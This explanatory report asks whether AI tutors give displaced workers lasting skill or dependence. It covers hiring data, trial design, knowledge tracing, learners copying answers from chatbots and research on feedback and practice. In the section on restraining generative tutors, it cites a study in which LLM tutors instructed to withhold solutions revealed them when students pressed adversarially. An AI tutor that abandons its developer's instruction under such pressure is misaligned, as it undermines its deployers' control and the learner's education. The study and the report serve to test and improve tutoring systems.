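# AI tutors for retraining displaced workers: lasting skill or dependence on the AI

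## What AI retraining promises and what would count as success

Retraining is instruction meant to move an adult into a different occupation or a substantially changed version of the old one. Governments have long offered it to displaced workers, who lost stable jobs because an employer cut, moved or automated the work. Generative AI, the family of models that produce text, code or images on request, has renewed interest in retraining, and governments, charities and AI companies now propose that AI tutors do much of the teaching. An AI tutor is software that sets tasks, judges the learner's responses and gives help meant to leave the learner able to do the task. Most AI tutors built before generative AI are intelligent tutoring systems, which use an explicit model of the subject and of what the learner knows. Newer ones often run on a general-purpose chatbot.

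The hope is that AI tutors will offer patient one-to-one teaching at any hour, at a price a public programme can afford. Money and political promises have followed. *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026) reports that RAISE US, a nonpartisan American organisation working on the AI transition, has raised more than $500 million. A Brookings report on state policy lists a "right to retraining" among the ideas in circulation, and AI companies back retraining funds of their own. But earlier retraining programmes have had modest effects on average, and Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, thought it unclear whether they had worked very well.

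Denise is an invented example of a worker AI retraining promises to help. She is 41 and has spent nine years answering customers' calls for an insurer, which moves most of those calls to a chatbot and lays her off. A state programme offers her a free six-month course in IT support, which involves fixing other people's problems with laptops, passwords, printers and network connections. She studies at home with an AI tutor, which gives her practice faults to fix and comments on how she tackles them. At the end she gets a certificate, and the programme counts her as a success in its annual report.

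### Five links between the course and a lasting job

The certificate proves little. Five things have to happen for the tutor to leave Denise better off some years later, and each needs its own evidence.

1. She uses the tutor. Enrolment is poor evidence of this, and so are hours logged in, since a course can sit open in a browser while she makes dinner. A count of the faults she tried to fix is better.
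2. She gains skill. The measure here is unassisted performance, meaning how well she does the task with the AI unavailable. Her scores during lessons mix her own skill with the tutor's help.
3. She keeps the skill when the help changes. The tutor stops when the course does, and her new employer may use a different AI system or none. Retention is her unassisted performance on the same kind of fault after a delay. Transfer is her use of the skill on new faults, in a new setting or with different tools.
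4. She gets a job through it. Someone with nine years of steady work might have found a job anyway, so the fact that she has one cannot settle the matter.
5. She keeps that job as AI improves. Software took over her last occupation, and it may do the same to this one.

Losses at each step compound. If four in five people complete each of the five steps, only about 33 of every 100 who receive the offer reach the end (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), although a report on any single step would show an 80% success rate. Real programmes don't follow this sequence exactly, because some people get a job without having learned much.

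The third link is the easiest to overlook. Suppose Denise fixes 50% of practice faults before the course, 90% with the AI's help, and 66% once she no longer has it. Her gain with the AI is 40 percentage points, and she keeps 16 of them without it. Her carry-over, the share of that gain she keeps, is therefore 16 divided by 40, or 40%. Even those 16 points may not be due to the tutor, since six months of practice with a textbook would also have taught her something.

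### When a chatbot is a tutor and when it is an assistant

An AI assistant is software that helps get a task done, whether or not the user learns anything. Suppose a practice ticket describes a laptop that cannot reach the office printer. If Denise pastes the ticket into a chatbot and copies the steps it lists into the answer box, the chatbot works as an assistant. If she tells the same chatbot what she would check first, asks whether her reasoning holds and then tries the next step herself, it works as a tutor, because she does the diagnosis.

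People use the same AI product both to automate tasks and to complement their own work. Researchers have sorted conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, into five patterns, which *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reproduces with examples. Two patterns count as automation. In one, the user hands over a whole job, such as formatting a document; in the other, the user pastes in a program that gives an error and asks for a fix. The other three count as complementing the person. They are "learning", such as asking for an explanation of neural networks; "validation", such as asking for a check of the logic in a database query the user has written; and drafting something jointly over several rounds.

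These labels describe what people asked for, which is weak evidence of what they learned. The person who asked about neural networks may soon have forgotten the answer. The person who wrote the query first at least practised writing one, so "validation" requests may often teach more than "learning" requests. A course designer also cannot guarantee learning by instructing the tutor to hold back answers, because Denise can open a second chatbot in another window.

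### Dependence on help and dependence on a supplier

Reliance means letting the AI do part of a task. That is fine in itself, and many IT support desks will expect it. Reliance becomes dependence when the person cannot do the work acceptably without the AI. If Denise can close tickets quickly with a chatbot but cannot resolve them when it is down, or cannot tell when its advice is wrong, she is dependent on it.

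Dependence on one supplier is a separate problem from dependence on AI. Denise might diagnose faults well on her own and still be tied to a single company, because its platform holds her training record, only its partners recognise her certificate, and she has learned to use only its tools. A worker can also depend on AI without depending on one company, if she can't do the job unaided but does it equally well with any of several rival chatbots.

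Dependence on AI help and dependence on one supplier need different tests. The first can be tested by taking away all AI, and the second by swapping one company's product for another's and asking what the learner can take along. The remedies also differ, since more unaided practice does not help a worker whose certificate is accepted only by one company's partners, and a portable certificate does not help someone who cannot find the fault without help.

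### What is known about displacement so far

Denise's story begins with a layoff, but in the American figures, only a small share of layoffs so far clearly trace back to AI. The stronger evidence concerns people whom employers never hired.

The most detailed data come from payrolls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, economists at Stanford, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how susceptible an occupation's tasks are to automation by large language models, and divided them into fifths. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. The economists found no sign of economy-wide displacement.

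Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 rather than 110, with November 2022 set at 100). A year earlier, the same calculation gave a shortfall of 15%. Fain compares the 19% with a figure of 13% for the previous summer, which overstates how much the gap widened. The 13% came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Experienced workers show no similar gap.

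The shortfall arose because employers hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, not because young workers left or lost those jobs at a rising rate. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the broader workforce. Unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 because people there take longer to find new work, not because they lose jobs faster. This is a problem for retraining programmes because the difficulty is at the fourth link, where a tutor has least influence.

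It is unsettled whether AI caused the shortfall, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results only as description. Their own checks give some grounds for doubt. When they account for the share of workers in each occupation who hold degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT appeared. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only about 2 in a large national survey, an estimate statistically compatible with no gap. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. The declines also cluster in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks and are absent where they use it mainly to complement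 their own work. This pattern is probably the best evidence that AI played a role, because an ordinary hiring slump would be unlikely to produce it.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, estimates that initial employment among the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026 and found none. These results may not conflict, because a graduate who settles for a worse job is not unemployed.

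Evidence on layoffs themselves is thinner. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from exposed occupations through May 2026, although claims rose among college-educated workers in those occupations and in the San Francisco Bay Area. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, cited in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion.

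Employers' announcements swing too much from month to month to settle the matter. Companies planned 75,321 job cuts in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026) and attributed 28% of them to AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). There were more than sixteen times as many AI-attributed cuts as in October (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). The technology did not change that much in a month, so these stated reasons reflect which companies happened to announce plans, and perhaps which explanation they expected investors to like.

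At 41, Denise is outside the age group with the clearest losses, but her age may not protect her. The payroll researchers sort people by age, which usually goes with experience, and she would have no experience in IT support. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that, according to analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs, AI layoffs are hurting workers of 35 and over most, and finding a job takes about five weeks longer. Customer service representatives and computer user support specialists are also both in the most exposed fifth of the Stanford ranking, so the course would take her from one exposed occupation to another.

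### How researchers measure whether a programme worked

If Denise finds work four months after the course, nobody can observe what would have happened to her without it. Comparing people who took the course with people who did not helps little, because those who sign up tend to be more motivated, or less desperate for immediate wages, than those who do not.

A randomised trial avoids this problem by using a lottery to decide who is offered the course. Suppose 400 laid-off agents apply, and 200 chosen at random are offered the course while the other 200 get the usual job-centre services. A year later, 110 of the first group (55%) have jobs, against 96 of the second (48%). The programme's estimated effect is the difference of 7 percentage points, although a provider might advertise the 55%. Even that difference could be due to chance, because with groups this small the usual 95% range of uncertainty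 runs from about 3 points worse to 17 points better. This is why trials of employment programmes need large numbers of participants.

Those 7 points are an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being offered a programme, counting everyone who was offered it, whether or not they used it. Suppose 140 of the 200 used the tutor, and 84 of them (60%) found jobs. Comparing their 60% with the comparison group's 48% gives 12 points, but this overstates the tutor's effect because the 140 selected themselves and some of their advantage comes from their own drive. If the offer did nothing for the 60 who ignored it, a fairer estimate for users is 7 points divided by the 70% who took part, or 10 points. A government deciding whether to fund the course should look first at the 7-point effect, since it cannot make people log in.

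Jobs are easy to count, but tests use different scales, so researchers compare their results with an effect size. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If the tutor group averages 64 on an unaided IT test, the comparison group averages 60 and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average member of the tutor group would outscore about 66% of the comparison group. The same 4-point difference on a test with a standard deviation of 20 would give an effect size of only 0.2. An employer can't judge from either effect size whether a learner is good enough for the job. A help desk that requires a score of 75 would turn away the average applicant from both groups.

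## How an AI tutor tracks knowledge and decides when to help

Researchers can test Denise once, after the course ends, but her tutor has to estimate what she knows many times in an evening from a few clicks and typed lines. It uses each estimate to choose her next practice fault and decide how much help to give her. Intelligent tutoring systems, which date from the late 1960s, do this with explicit rules and formulas, so it is fairly easy to see where the process works and how a learner with a chatbot can break it.

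### Choosing a task and helping with its steps

*The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) describes a tutoring system as two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop runs once per task and selects the task, which typically takes the learner a few minutes to an hour. The inner loop runs once per step within the task and gives feedback and hints. Software that marks only the final answer has no inner loop, and researchers usually call it computer-aided instruction.

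Suppose a practice ticket describes a laptop that shows a working Wi-Fi connection but can't open any websites. Denise might first try another laptop on the same network, then contact a server by its numeric address, and then by its name. If the address works and the name fails, she should suspect DNS, the service that looks up the address for a name.

To follow Denise's work, the tutor needs a model of the subject. Its developers split the subject into knowledge components, small pieces such as "if the address works and the name fails, suspect DNS". *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) studied a system with several hundred such rules. The system could solve each programming exercise alongside the student and match the student's steps to rules. But if a step needs three components and Denise gets it wrong, the tutor can't tell which one she lacks,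 and if she gets it right, she may have used trial and error.

The tutor also keeps a learner model, a record that often includes an estimate of how well the learner has mastered each component. The outer loop can use this model to pick the next task, although some systems follow a fixed order or let the learner choose from a menu. Under mastery learning, the tutor keeps setting tasks from one unit until the estimate passes a threshold. More elaborate systems look for a task that combines many components the learner has mastered with one or two new ones. Either approach needs many problems, perhaps 500 for a one-semester course by VanLehn's estimate, and people wrote most of them by hand.

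Hints within a task usually start weak and get stronger. The tutor might first point out that the laptop reached the server by its address. If Denise asks again, it explains that a DNS fault stops names from working but doesn't affect addresses. The last hint, which researchers call the bottom-out hint, is to correct the DNS setting. Many systems wait for the learner to ask, while others step in after repeated errors. *Piloting Intelligent Tutoring Systems to Enhance Sectoral Training Programs* (Cade, Amin and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype IT-support tutor that gives one hint, allows a second try and then shows the answer.

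The timing of feedback probably affects what the learner can do alone. If the tutor immediately marks every wrong step in red, Denise never has to notice her own mistakes, but on a real help desk she will have to. Designers can address this by "fading", or giving a lot of help early and withdrawing it as the learner improves. Sherlock, a tutor that taught Air Force technicians to find faults in electronic equipment, gave no feedback during a problem unless the trainee did something dangerous. Afterwards, it could show the trainee's steps next to an expert's. This seems a good model for IT support, where diagnosis is most of the job, but VanLehn catalogued design options without comparing their results.

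### Estimating what the learner knows

The classic way to fill in the learner model is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson (1994) set out in *Knowledge tracing*. It assumes that a learner either knows a component or does not. The tutor cannot observe which, so it keeps a probability, L, that the learner knows it, and revises L after every answer. The method needs four numbers for each component:

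- The prior is the value of L before any practice.
- The learning rate, T, is the chance that someone who does not know the component picks it up from one attempt.
- The slip rate, S, is the chance that someone who knows it gets the step wrong anyway.
- The guess rate, G, is the chance that someone who does not know it gets the step right anyway.

Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021), in *pyBKT*, give the formulas. The tutor first revises L in the light of the answer, to get a new probability K:

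After a correct answer, K = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

After a wrong answer, K = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

It then allows for the chance that the attempt itself taught the learner something:

New L = K + (1 − K)T

Suppose the prior for the DNS rule is 0.3, the learning rate is 0.1, the slip rate is 0.1 and the guess rate is 0.2. Denise gets her first DNS step right. Of all learners, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 know the rule and get the step right, and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 don't know it but guess correctly. K is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66, and the allowance for learning brings L to 0.69. A second correct answer raises L to 0.92 and a third to 0.98. Corbett and Anderson's programming tutor counted a rule as mastered at 0.95, so by that standard Denise would finish DNS after three tickets.

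If she had got the first step wrong, L would have dropped to 0.15. A wrong answer after three correct ones would lower it only to 0.89, because under the model an error at that point is probably a slip.

These example values are plausible. When Badrinath and colleagues fitted the model to school pupils' answers on factoring polynomials, they got a prior of 0.17, a learning rate of 0.13 and a guess rate of 0.26. However, *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* shows that the method works as intended only when these values fall within a certain range. This is because a correct answer multiplies the odds that the learner knows the component by (1 − S)/G, which is 4.5 in Denise's case. If the guess rate equalled 1 − S, the multiplier would be 1 and a correct answer would leave the odds unchanged. If the guess rate were higher still, a correct answer would lower them.

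In a study of 25 students in an introductory programming course, Corbett and Anderson tested how well the estimate predicts performance outside the tutor. Everyone did at least 40 exercises, and the tutor added more, 23 on average, until each student's estimate for every rule reached 0.95. Students who needed more exercises to reach this "mastery" level did worse on a quiz afterwards, with a correlation of −0.44, which suggests that the tutor had not brought everyone to the same level.

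Some of this may have little to do with the model, since the quiz used a different coding environment and some students prepared for it more than others. But Corbett and Anderson also suspected that the tutor was overestimating its slower students, because it used the same four numbers for everyone. They thought some students might have learned rules that worked on the simple exercises but failed on later, more complex ones. An earlier study had found higher test scores with the extra exercises than without them, so the estimates were useful for assigning practice, but they are much weaker evidence that a learner can do the work elsewhere.

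The standard model also leaves out forgetting. If Denise reaches 0.98 in March and starts a job in September, her record still shows 0.98. Badrinath and colleagues cite work in which learners were less accurate the longer it had been since their last answer. Newer software, such as the package in *StanBKT* (2026), includes an optional forgetting rate. A provider that wants to report lasting skill should at least turn it on, and preferably test people again.

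### When a correct answer stops being evidence

Learners were getting answers out of tutoring software long before ChatGPT. Some click quickly through the hints until the last one gives the answer. Others enter 1, 2, 3, 4 until the software accepts a number. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) called this "gaming the system" in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*. They watched for it in 70 pupils, aged about 12 to 14, who were learning to draw scatterplots with tutoring software.

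About a quarter of the pupils gamed the tutor at least once, but only eight did so often. Those eight scored 44% on the test afterwards, compared with 78% for pupils who never gamed. Most of that gap could be because the frequent gamers were already struggling, as they had scored only 8% before the lesson. A fairer comparison is with the 24 non-gamers who started about as low, who scored 68% afterwards. With so few frequent gamers, that 24-point gap could still be chance (p = 0.10), and even a statistically significant gap would not prove that gaming caused it.

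Gaming had a stronger link with poor scores than idle conversation did, even though pupils spent only 3% of their time on gaming and 11% on conversation, so lost time doesn't seem to be the explanation. A plausible reason is that pupils who chat come back to the same unsolved problem, while gaming lets them move on without solving it.

*Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* reports that 10–40% of students gamed the systems researchers had studied at least some of the time. Baker and colleagues suspected that helplessness, or a focus on performance over learning, drove gaming more than boredom did. If so, gaming may be likely in retraining, since many displaced workers need the certificate quickly and have not studied for years.

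Designers have tried deducting points for hints and making learners wait for the final one. In *Help Helps, but only so Much*, Aleven, Roll and colleagues gave students feedback on how they used help, and the students became more deliberate about asking for it. Blocking the final hint would probably be a mistake. In *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) argue that some students who skip to the final hint study it as a worked example. They used students' response times to distinguish this kind of study from copying, and their model predicted learning.

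All these remedies depend on the tutor having given the hint and logged it. If Denise pastes the ticket into a chatbot in another window, the tutor records only a correct answer. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, her guess rate becomes 0.9, because she will get the step right that often even when she doesn't know the rule.

| Estimated mastery | Guess rate 0.2 | Guess rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
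| Before practice | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After one correct answer | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| After two | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| After three | 0.98 | 0.49 |

At a guess rate of 0.9, people who know the rule and people who don't are both right 90% of the time, so an answer, right or wrong, gives no information about which group Denise is in. K would stay at 0.30, but it rises to 0.37 because the model includes a 10% chance that each attempt teaches the rule. That assumption alone would raise Denise's estimate past the 0.95 threshold after 26 pasted answers.

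That result assumes the tutor accounts for the chatbot. In practice it would probably keep using 0.2, and its estimate would follow the left-hand column. After three pasted answers, it would put her probability of mastery at 0.98, although the real probability would still be 0.30 if copying taught her nothing. The outer loop would then stop setting DNS problems and move her on to harder tickets. Re-estimating the four numbers from recent learners' answers might not help, because widespread copying could inflate the estimates of prior knowledge or learning speed.

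Students seem to be using chatbots this way. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined ten years of records from ALEKS, an adaptive mathematics tutor with more than four million students a year. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require manipulating a plot on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In an ALEKS placement test, students also sped up on word problems when unsupervised, but not when a proctor was in the room.

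On review questions in the supervised test, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would once have had a 60% chance of getting such a question right would now have about a 53% chance. For unsupervised tests, the same comparison shows an 85% rise in the odds. So the records improved where students could copy and got worse where they couldn't, as one would expect from the knowledge-tracing example.

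The researchers inferred AI use from these patterns and did not observe it, but it is hard to think of another explanation for a change that appears only on problems students can paste and only when nobody is watching. Their estimate of the decline under supervision is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%. It also compares types of question over time, so it cannot show that the students who rushed were the ones who later failed. Several of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, though the finding that students bypass the product does not favor the company.

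One response is to treat suspicious answers as weaker evidence. *Beyond Response Scoring* (2026) describes a system that grades short mathematics answers. A detector estimates the probability that AI helped write each answer and passes it to the component that tracks the student's knowledge. In knowledge tracing, this is like raising the guess rate for a doubtful answer. The idea is sensible, but the detector needs text to examine. If an IT-support exercise asks Denise to pick a setting from a menu or type one command, a copied answer looks the same as her own.

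### Restraining a generative tutor

A classic tutor can give only the help its developers built in, but a generative tutor may give too much, because a chatbot can usually solve the whole exercise and tends to do so when asked. A language model writes each message from the conversation so far and any instructions and documents the developer supplied. It has no explicit list of knowledge components or running estimate of mastery unless someone adds them.

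The simplest way to restrain a tutor is a standing instruction to ask guiding questions and withhold the final answer. Study modes in general chatbots, such as the one OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025, work in much the same way, and the user can turn them off. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, found that tutors told to withhold a solution often revealed it under pressure from the student, though the study tested mostly small open models. A tutor can also follow the instruction and still do too much, for example by asking Denise "Could it be the DNS setting?", which does the diagnosis for her.

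An AI tutor can also give wrong explanations, which beginners may struggle to notice. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the model a teacher's solution and notes on common mistakes, and by training it further on good teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports on a British school mathematics platform that used both methods. LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching, received each question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. Human tutors checked every message before it was sent, and pupils in these sessions did at least as well as those with a human tutor alone.

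The tutors found factual errors in only five of the 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted. That is impressive, but the messages covered school mathematics, and LearnLM received the misconception in advance. If Denise asks about a fault that no instructor has written up, the model can use only its general knowledge.

The human tutors still changed about a quarter of the drafts, most often to adjust the pace. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. This matters more for someone studying alone at home. Giving answers too readily teaches little, but a learner who has to wait too long for them may switch to an ordinary chatbot.

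LearnLM also had no information about earlier sessions. One tutor missed being able to greet a pupil she had already helped twice, but the bigger loss is to teaching, because without a record an AI tutor cannot distinguish Denise's first DNS fault from her tenth and has no basis for gradually reducing its help. Some general chatbots keep notes on past conversations, but a note that she "finds networking hard" is much less precise than an estimate for each component that rises and falls with her answers.

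Developers can restore the outer loop by pairing a chatbot with a separate algorithm that chooses practice problems. A University of Pennsylvania team did this in a Python course, according to The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet. The algorithm used students' answers, how often they revised their code and the quality of their conversations with the chatbot. All the students had the same tutor, which withheld answers, but those whose problems adapted to them did better on the final exam than those who followed a fixed sequence. Angel Chung, who developed the tutor, argued that a chatbot's replies alone are not personal enough because "students usually don't know what they don't know".

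This is probably the most promising of the designs, since it combines a chatbot's fluency with the older systems' control over practice. But the algorithm uses the learner's answers to choose the next problem, so it will choose badly if Denise gets her answers from another chatbot.

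## Why better performance with help can leave little skill behind

Denise's scores during the course may be a poor guide to what she can do six months later, even if she never opens a second chatbot. Psychologists distinguish performance, which can be observed during or just after practice, from learning, a lasting change that carries over to new situations. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which a change to practice often improved one while harming the other.

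In one of those experiments, people learned a new skill for their own jobs. The British postal service wanted its staff to type newly introduced postcodes, and Baddeley and Longman (1978) compared practice schedules for the training. Staff who practised for several hours a day reached any given standard in fewer days, but those who spread their practice out retained the skill better. Schmidt and Bjork (1992) add in *New Conceptualizations of Practice* that people learned least from the schedules they liked most.

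People can also learn while their performance isn't improving. Air Force trainees learning to track a moving target stopped improving when they got tired, but a test after a rest showed that they had kept learning.

Instructors watch the practice and rarely see the trainee at work months later, so they can easily mistake performance for learning.

### Constant feedback and the guidance hypothesis

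According to the guidance hypothesis, feedback helps people learn while they use it to reduce their errors, but harms learning once they rely on it. *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988) describes some of the early experiments. The US Army funded them because soldiers train with clear feedback and then have to shoot without it.

In one experiment, 72 undergraduates practised moving a slide along a track in exactly one second. One group saw its time after every attempt, and the others saw a graph of their times only after each set of 5, 10 or 15 attempts. During practice, the average bias was 22 milliseconds for the first group and 52 for the group that waited for 15 attempts. Ten minutes later, without feedback, the groups did about equally well. But after two days, the first group was off by about 51 milliseconds and the 15-attempt group by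 about 26.

Schmidt and Shapiro suspected that students who always saw their result never learned to sense their own errors. Alternatively, the feedback may become part of the task. Denise might learn to diagnose faults while the tutor shows a tick after each step, then struggle when the ticks stop.

Physical guidance has produced similar results. *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* (Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite) found that people guided to the right lever position by a device made fewer errors in practice but more errors later. In an older joystick experiment, the guided group did better during training but worse six weeks afterwards, when it was no better than a group that had only watched.

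The evidence for the feedback effect is weaker than textbooks imply when they present it as a basic principle. When Schmidt and Shapiro compared feedback on every attempt with feedback on every third, the difference two days later was small and could have been due to chance. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* pooled 37 studies with 1,145 participants. Less frequent feedback had an effect size of 0.21 on delayed tests and 0.06 on immediate ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning* describes the studies as severely underpowered, meaning they had too few participants to detect an effect of plausible size.

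The type of task may matter too. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learning a new arm movement retained it better with constant feedback than with feedback half the time. The researchers suggest that the guidance hypothesis holds mainly for simple laboratory movements. If so, it may not apply to IT support. However, Schooler and Anderson found in 1990 that people learning the programming language LISP did worse in practice with less feedback but remembered more afterwards. That is only one experiment, but learning to program is much closer to diagnosing a network fault than sliding a handle is.

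### Retrieval practice and desirable difficulties

The evidence for making learners recall what they study is stronger. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), students read short passages on topics such as sea otters, then either reread them or tried to recall them. Five minutes later, the rereaders remembered more. After two days and after a week, those who had practised recall remembered more, even though they had recalled only about 70% of the passage in practice and never saw the rest again.

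In 2003, Wheeler and colleagues found a similar reversal with word lists. People who had studied a list five times recalled about 75% less after a week than after five minutes. The drop was only about 30% for people who had studied the list once and tried to recall it four times.

Reading a chatbot's explanation is much like rereading. Denise follows each sentence, agrees with it and feels that she understands DNS, but she hasn't recalled anything from memory. To get the benefit of recall, she would have to close the explanation and write down what she would check, preferably the next day.

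Psychologists call obstacles of this kind desirable difficulties, because they make practice harder but learning more durable. Leaving gaps between attempts is the best established. In an experiment by Landauer and Bjork, people learned names and tried to recall each one three times. When the attempts came back to back, people got about 95% right during practice but only 33% half an hour later. When other names came in between, they got about 43% right during practice and 41% later. Gaps that grew longer each time led to the best later recall, at 48%. A tutor's dashboard showing practice scores would therefore have put the schedule with the worst later recall first.

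Varying the problems also helps. Van Merriënboer and colleagues had people find faults in a simulated chemical plant. Those who practised on a wide variety of faults made more mistakes during training but later solved more unfamiliar faults. This experiment resembles Denise's course more closely than the others do.

Much of this work used university students, who have had a lot of recent practice at studying, but the effect of spacing does seem to hold across ages. One experiment compared people aged 18 to 25 with people aged 61 to 76, which puts Denise, at 41, between the two groups. On an immediate test, both groups did better after massed practice, and on a later test, both did better after spaced practice.

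Making practice harder doesn't always help people learn. Schmidt and Bjork cite an experiment in which an unrelated task in the middle of practice made people worse both at the time and later. They argue that a difficulty helps when it exercises the same mental processes that the later task requires. A trainee repairing a laptop exercises those processes by choosing the next test to run, not by struggling with the tutor's confusing menus.

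Learners are poor judges of which training produces lasting skill. In one survey, 93% of students thought that massed study was more effective than spaced study. Ghodsian, Bjork and Benjamin (1997) warn that misjudging their own ability can lead trainees to prefer inferior training. A programme should therefore give little weight to learners' reports that the AI tutor taught them a lot.

### When more help teaches more

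Help is not harmful in itself. Suppose Denise has never heard of DNS. Working alone on the faulty laptop, she might spend forty minutes reinstalling the browser and learn only that this doesn't work. A worked example, which sets out the full solution step by step, would show her which test to run and what each result rules out.

Beginners often learn more from worked examples than from struggling unaided. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* cites many studies with this result and gives the usual explanation that solving a problem takes up mental capacity a beginner needs for understanding it. The paper's own experiment found that worked examples saved time and effort, but not that beginners and more advanced learners benefited differently.

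A chatbot's answer can serve as a worked example if Denise studies the steps and then tries a similar ticket without looking at them. The same is true of the final hint in older tutoring software.

In 2007 Koedinger and Aleven gave the name "assistance dilemma" to the problem of helping learners enough that they don't flounder, but not so much that they have nothing left to do. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a page from an American centre for research on learning, links the problem to the long dispute between advocates of direct instruction and of discovery. It argues that neither side will prove right in general, because the best level of help depends on the goal and on what the learner already knows.

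A 1975 experiment by Wood and Middleton studied young children, not adults, learning to assemble a puzzle. According to VanLehn and colleagues (2007), the children gained most from tutors who gave just enough information for the next move. Three tutors relied on demonstrating the whole assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, which the researchers called "disastrous". This doesn't necessarily contradict the research on worked examples, because a child who has watched a long sequence of moves has no written steps to go back to.

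The right amount of help also changes as the learner improves. Help that speeds up a beginner stops being useful to the same person later and can hold them back, which is called the expertise reversal effect. *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, by Pavlik and Koedinger, cites a 2001 paper on this by Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues, "When problem solving is superior to studying worked examples". A likely reason is that Denise would spend time reading steps she already knows when she could be recalling them herself.

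Similarly, research on movement skills has found that beginners with very little practice retain more if they drill one task at a time, but that mixing several tasks improves retention more once they have practiced further. So Denise's tutor might reasonably give her three DNS faults in a row on the first evening and mix DNS faults with printer and password problems after that.

Fading, or gradually reducing help, is the obvious way to act on this. Winstein and Schmidt tested it in 1990 with two groups practicing a movement. One group got feedback on every attempt. The other got it on every attempt at first, then less and less often, for half as much overall. The two groups did about equally well during practice, but the faded group did better on tests ten minutes and two days later, with a larger lead at two days. It also did better when the test included feedback on every attempt, so its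 advantage didn't come only from being used to working without feedback.

However, one of Winstein and Schmidt's own experiments found no harm from full feedback, as Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) note. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, young adults practising a balance task improved and kept the gain only if they got feedback on 67% of attempts, not on 0%, 33% or 100%. Gradually reducing feedback is probably a sensible default for an AI tutor, but these experiments don't show what schedule is right for IT support.

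### Calculating carry-over

Denise's carry-over of 40% used her own score before the course as the baseline. A control group that practises without the AI gives a fairer one:

Carry-over = (later unassisted score − control score) / (assisted score − control score)

Suppose the control group scores 50, and the tutor group scores 80 with the AI's help and 56 later without it. The help added 30 points, of which 6 remain, so carry-over is 6/30, or 0.2. If the tutor group later scored 45 instead, carry-over would be −5/30, or about −0.17. A negative value means harm, because these learners would have scored higher if they had practised without the AI.

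The calculation can mislead in two ways. First, the control group forgets too, so the later comparison should use its score on the same later test. If that score had fallen from 50 to 44, the tutor group's 56 would be a lead of 12 points, and carry-over would be 0.4. Second, carry-over falls if a better AI raises the assisted score but learners retain no more than before. If the assisted score rose to 95 and the later score stayed at 56, carry-over would drop from 0.2 to 0.13. Programmes should therefore report the lead in points as well as carry-over.

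### Four tests that separate learning from reliance

A single later score can't show why a learner fell short. Four tests, each changing one condition, come closer.

| Test | What Denise does | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, unassisted | Fixes a DNS fault without AI at the end of the lesson | The AI was doing the part she can't do |
| Delayed, unassisted | Fixes the same kind of fault a month later | She learned it and forgot it |
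| New task | Diagnoses a fault that she never practised | She memorised particular fixes |
| Different tool | Handles tickets with another company's AI | She learned one product more than the work |

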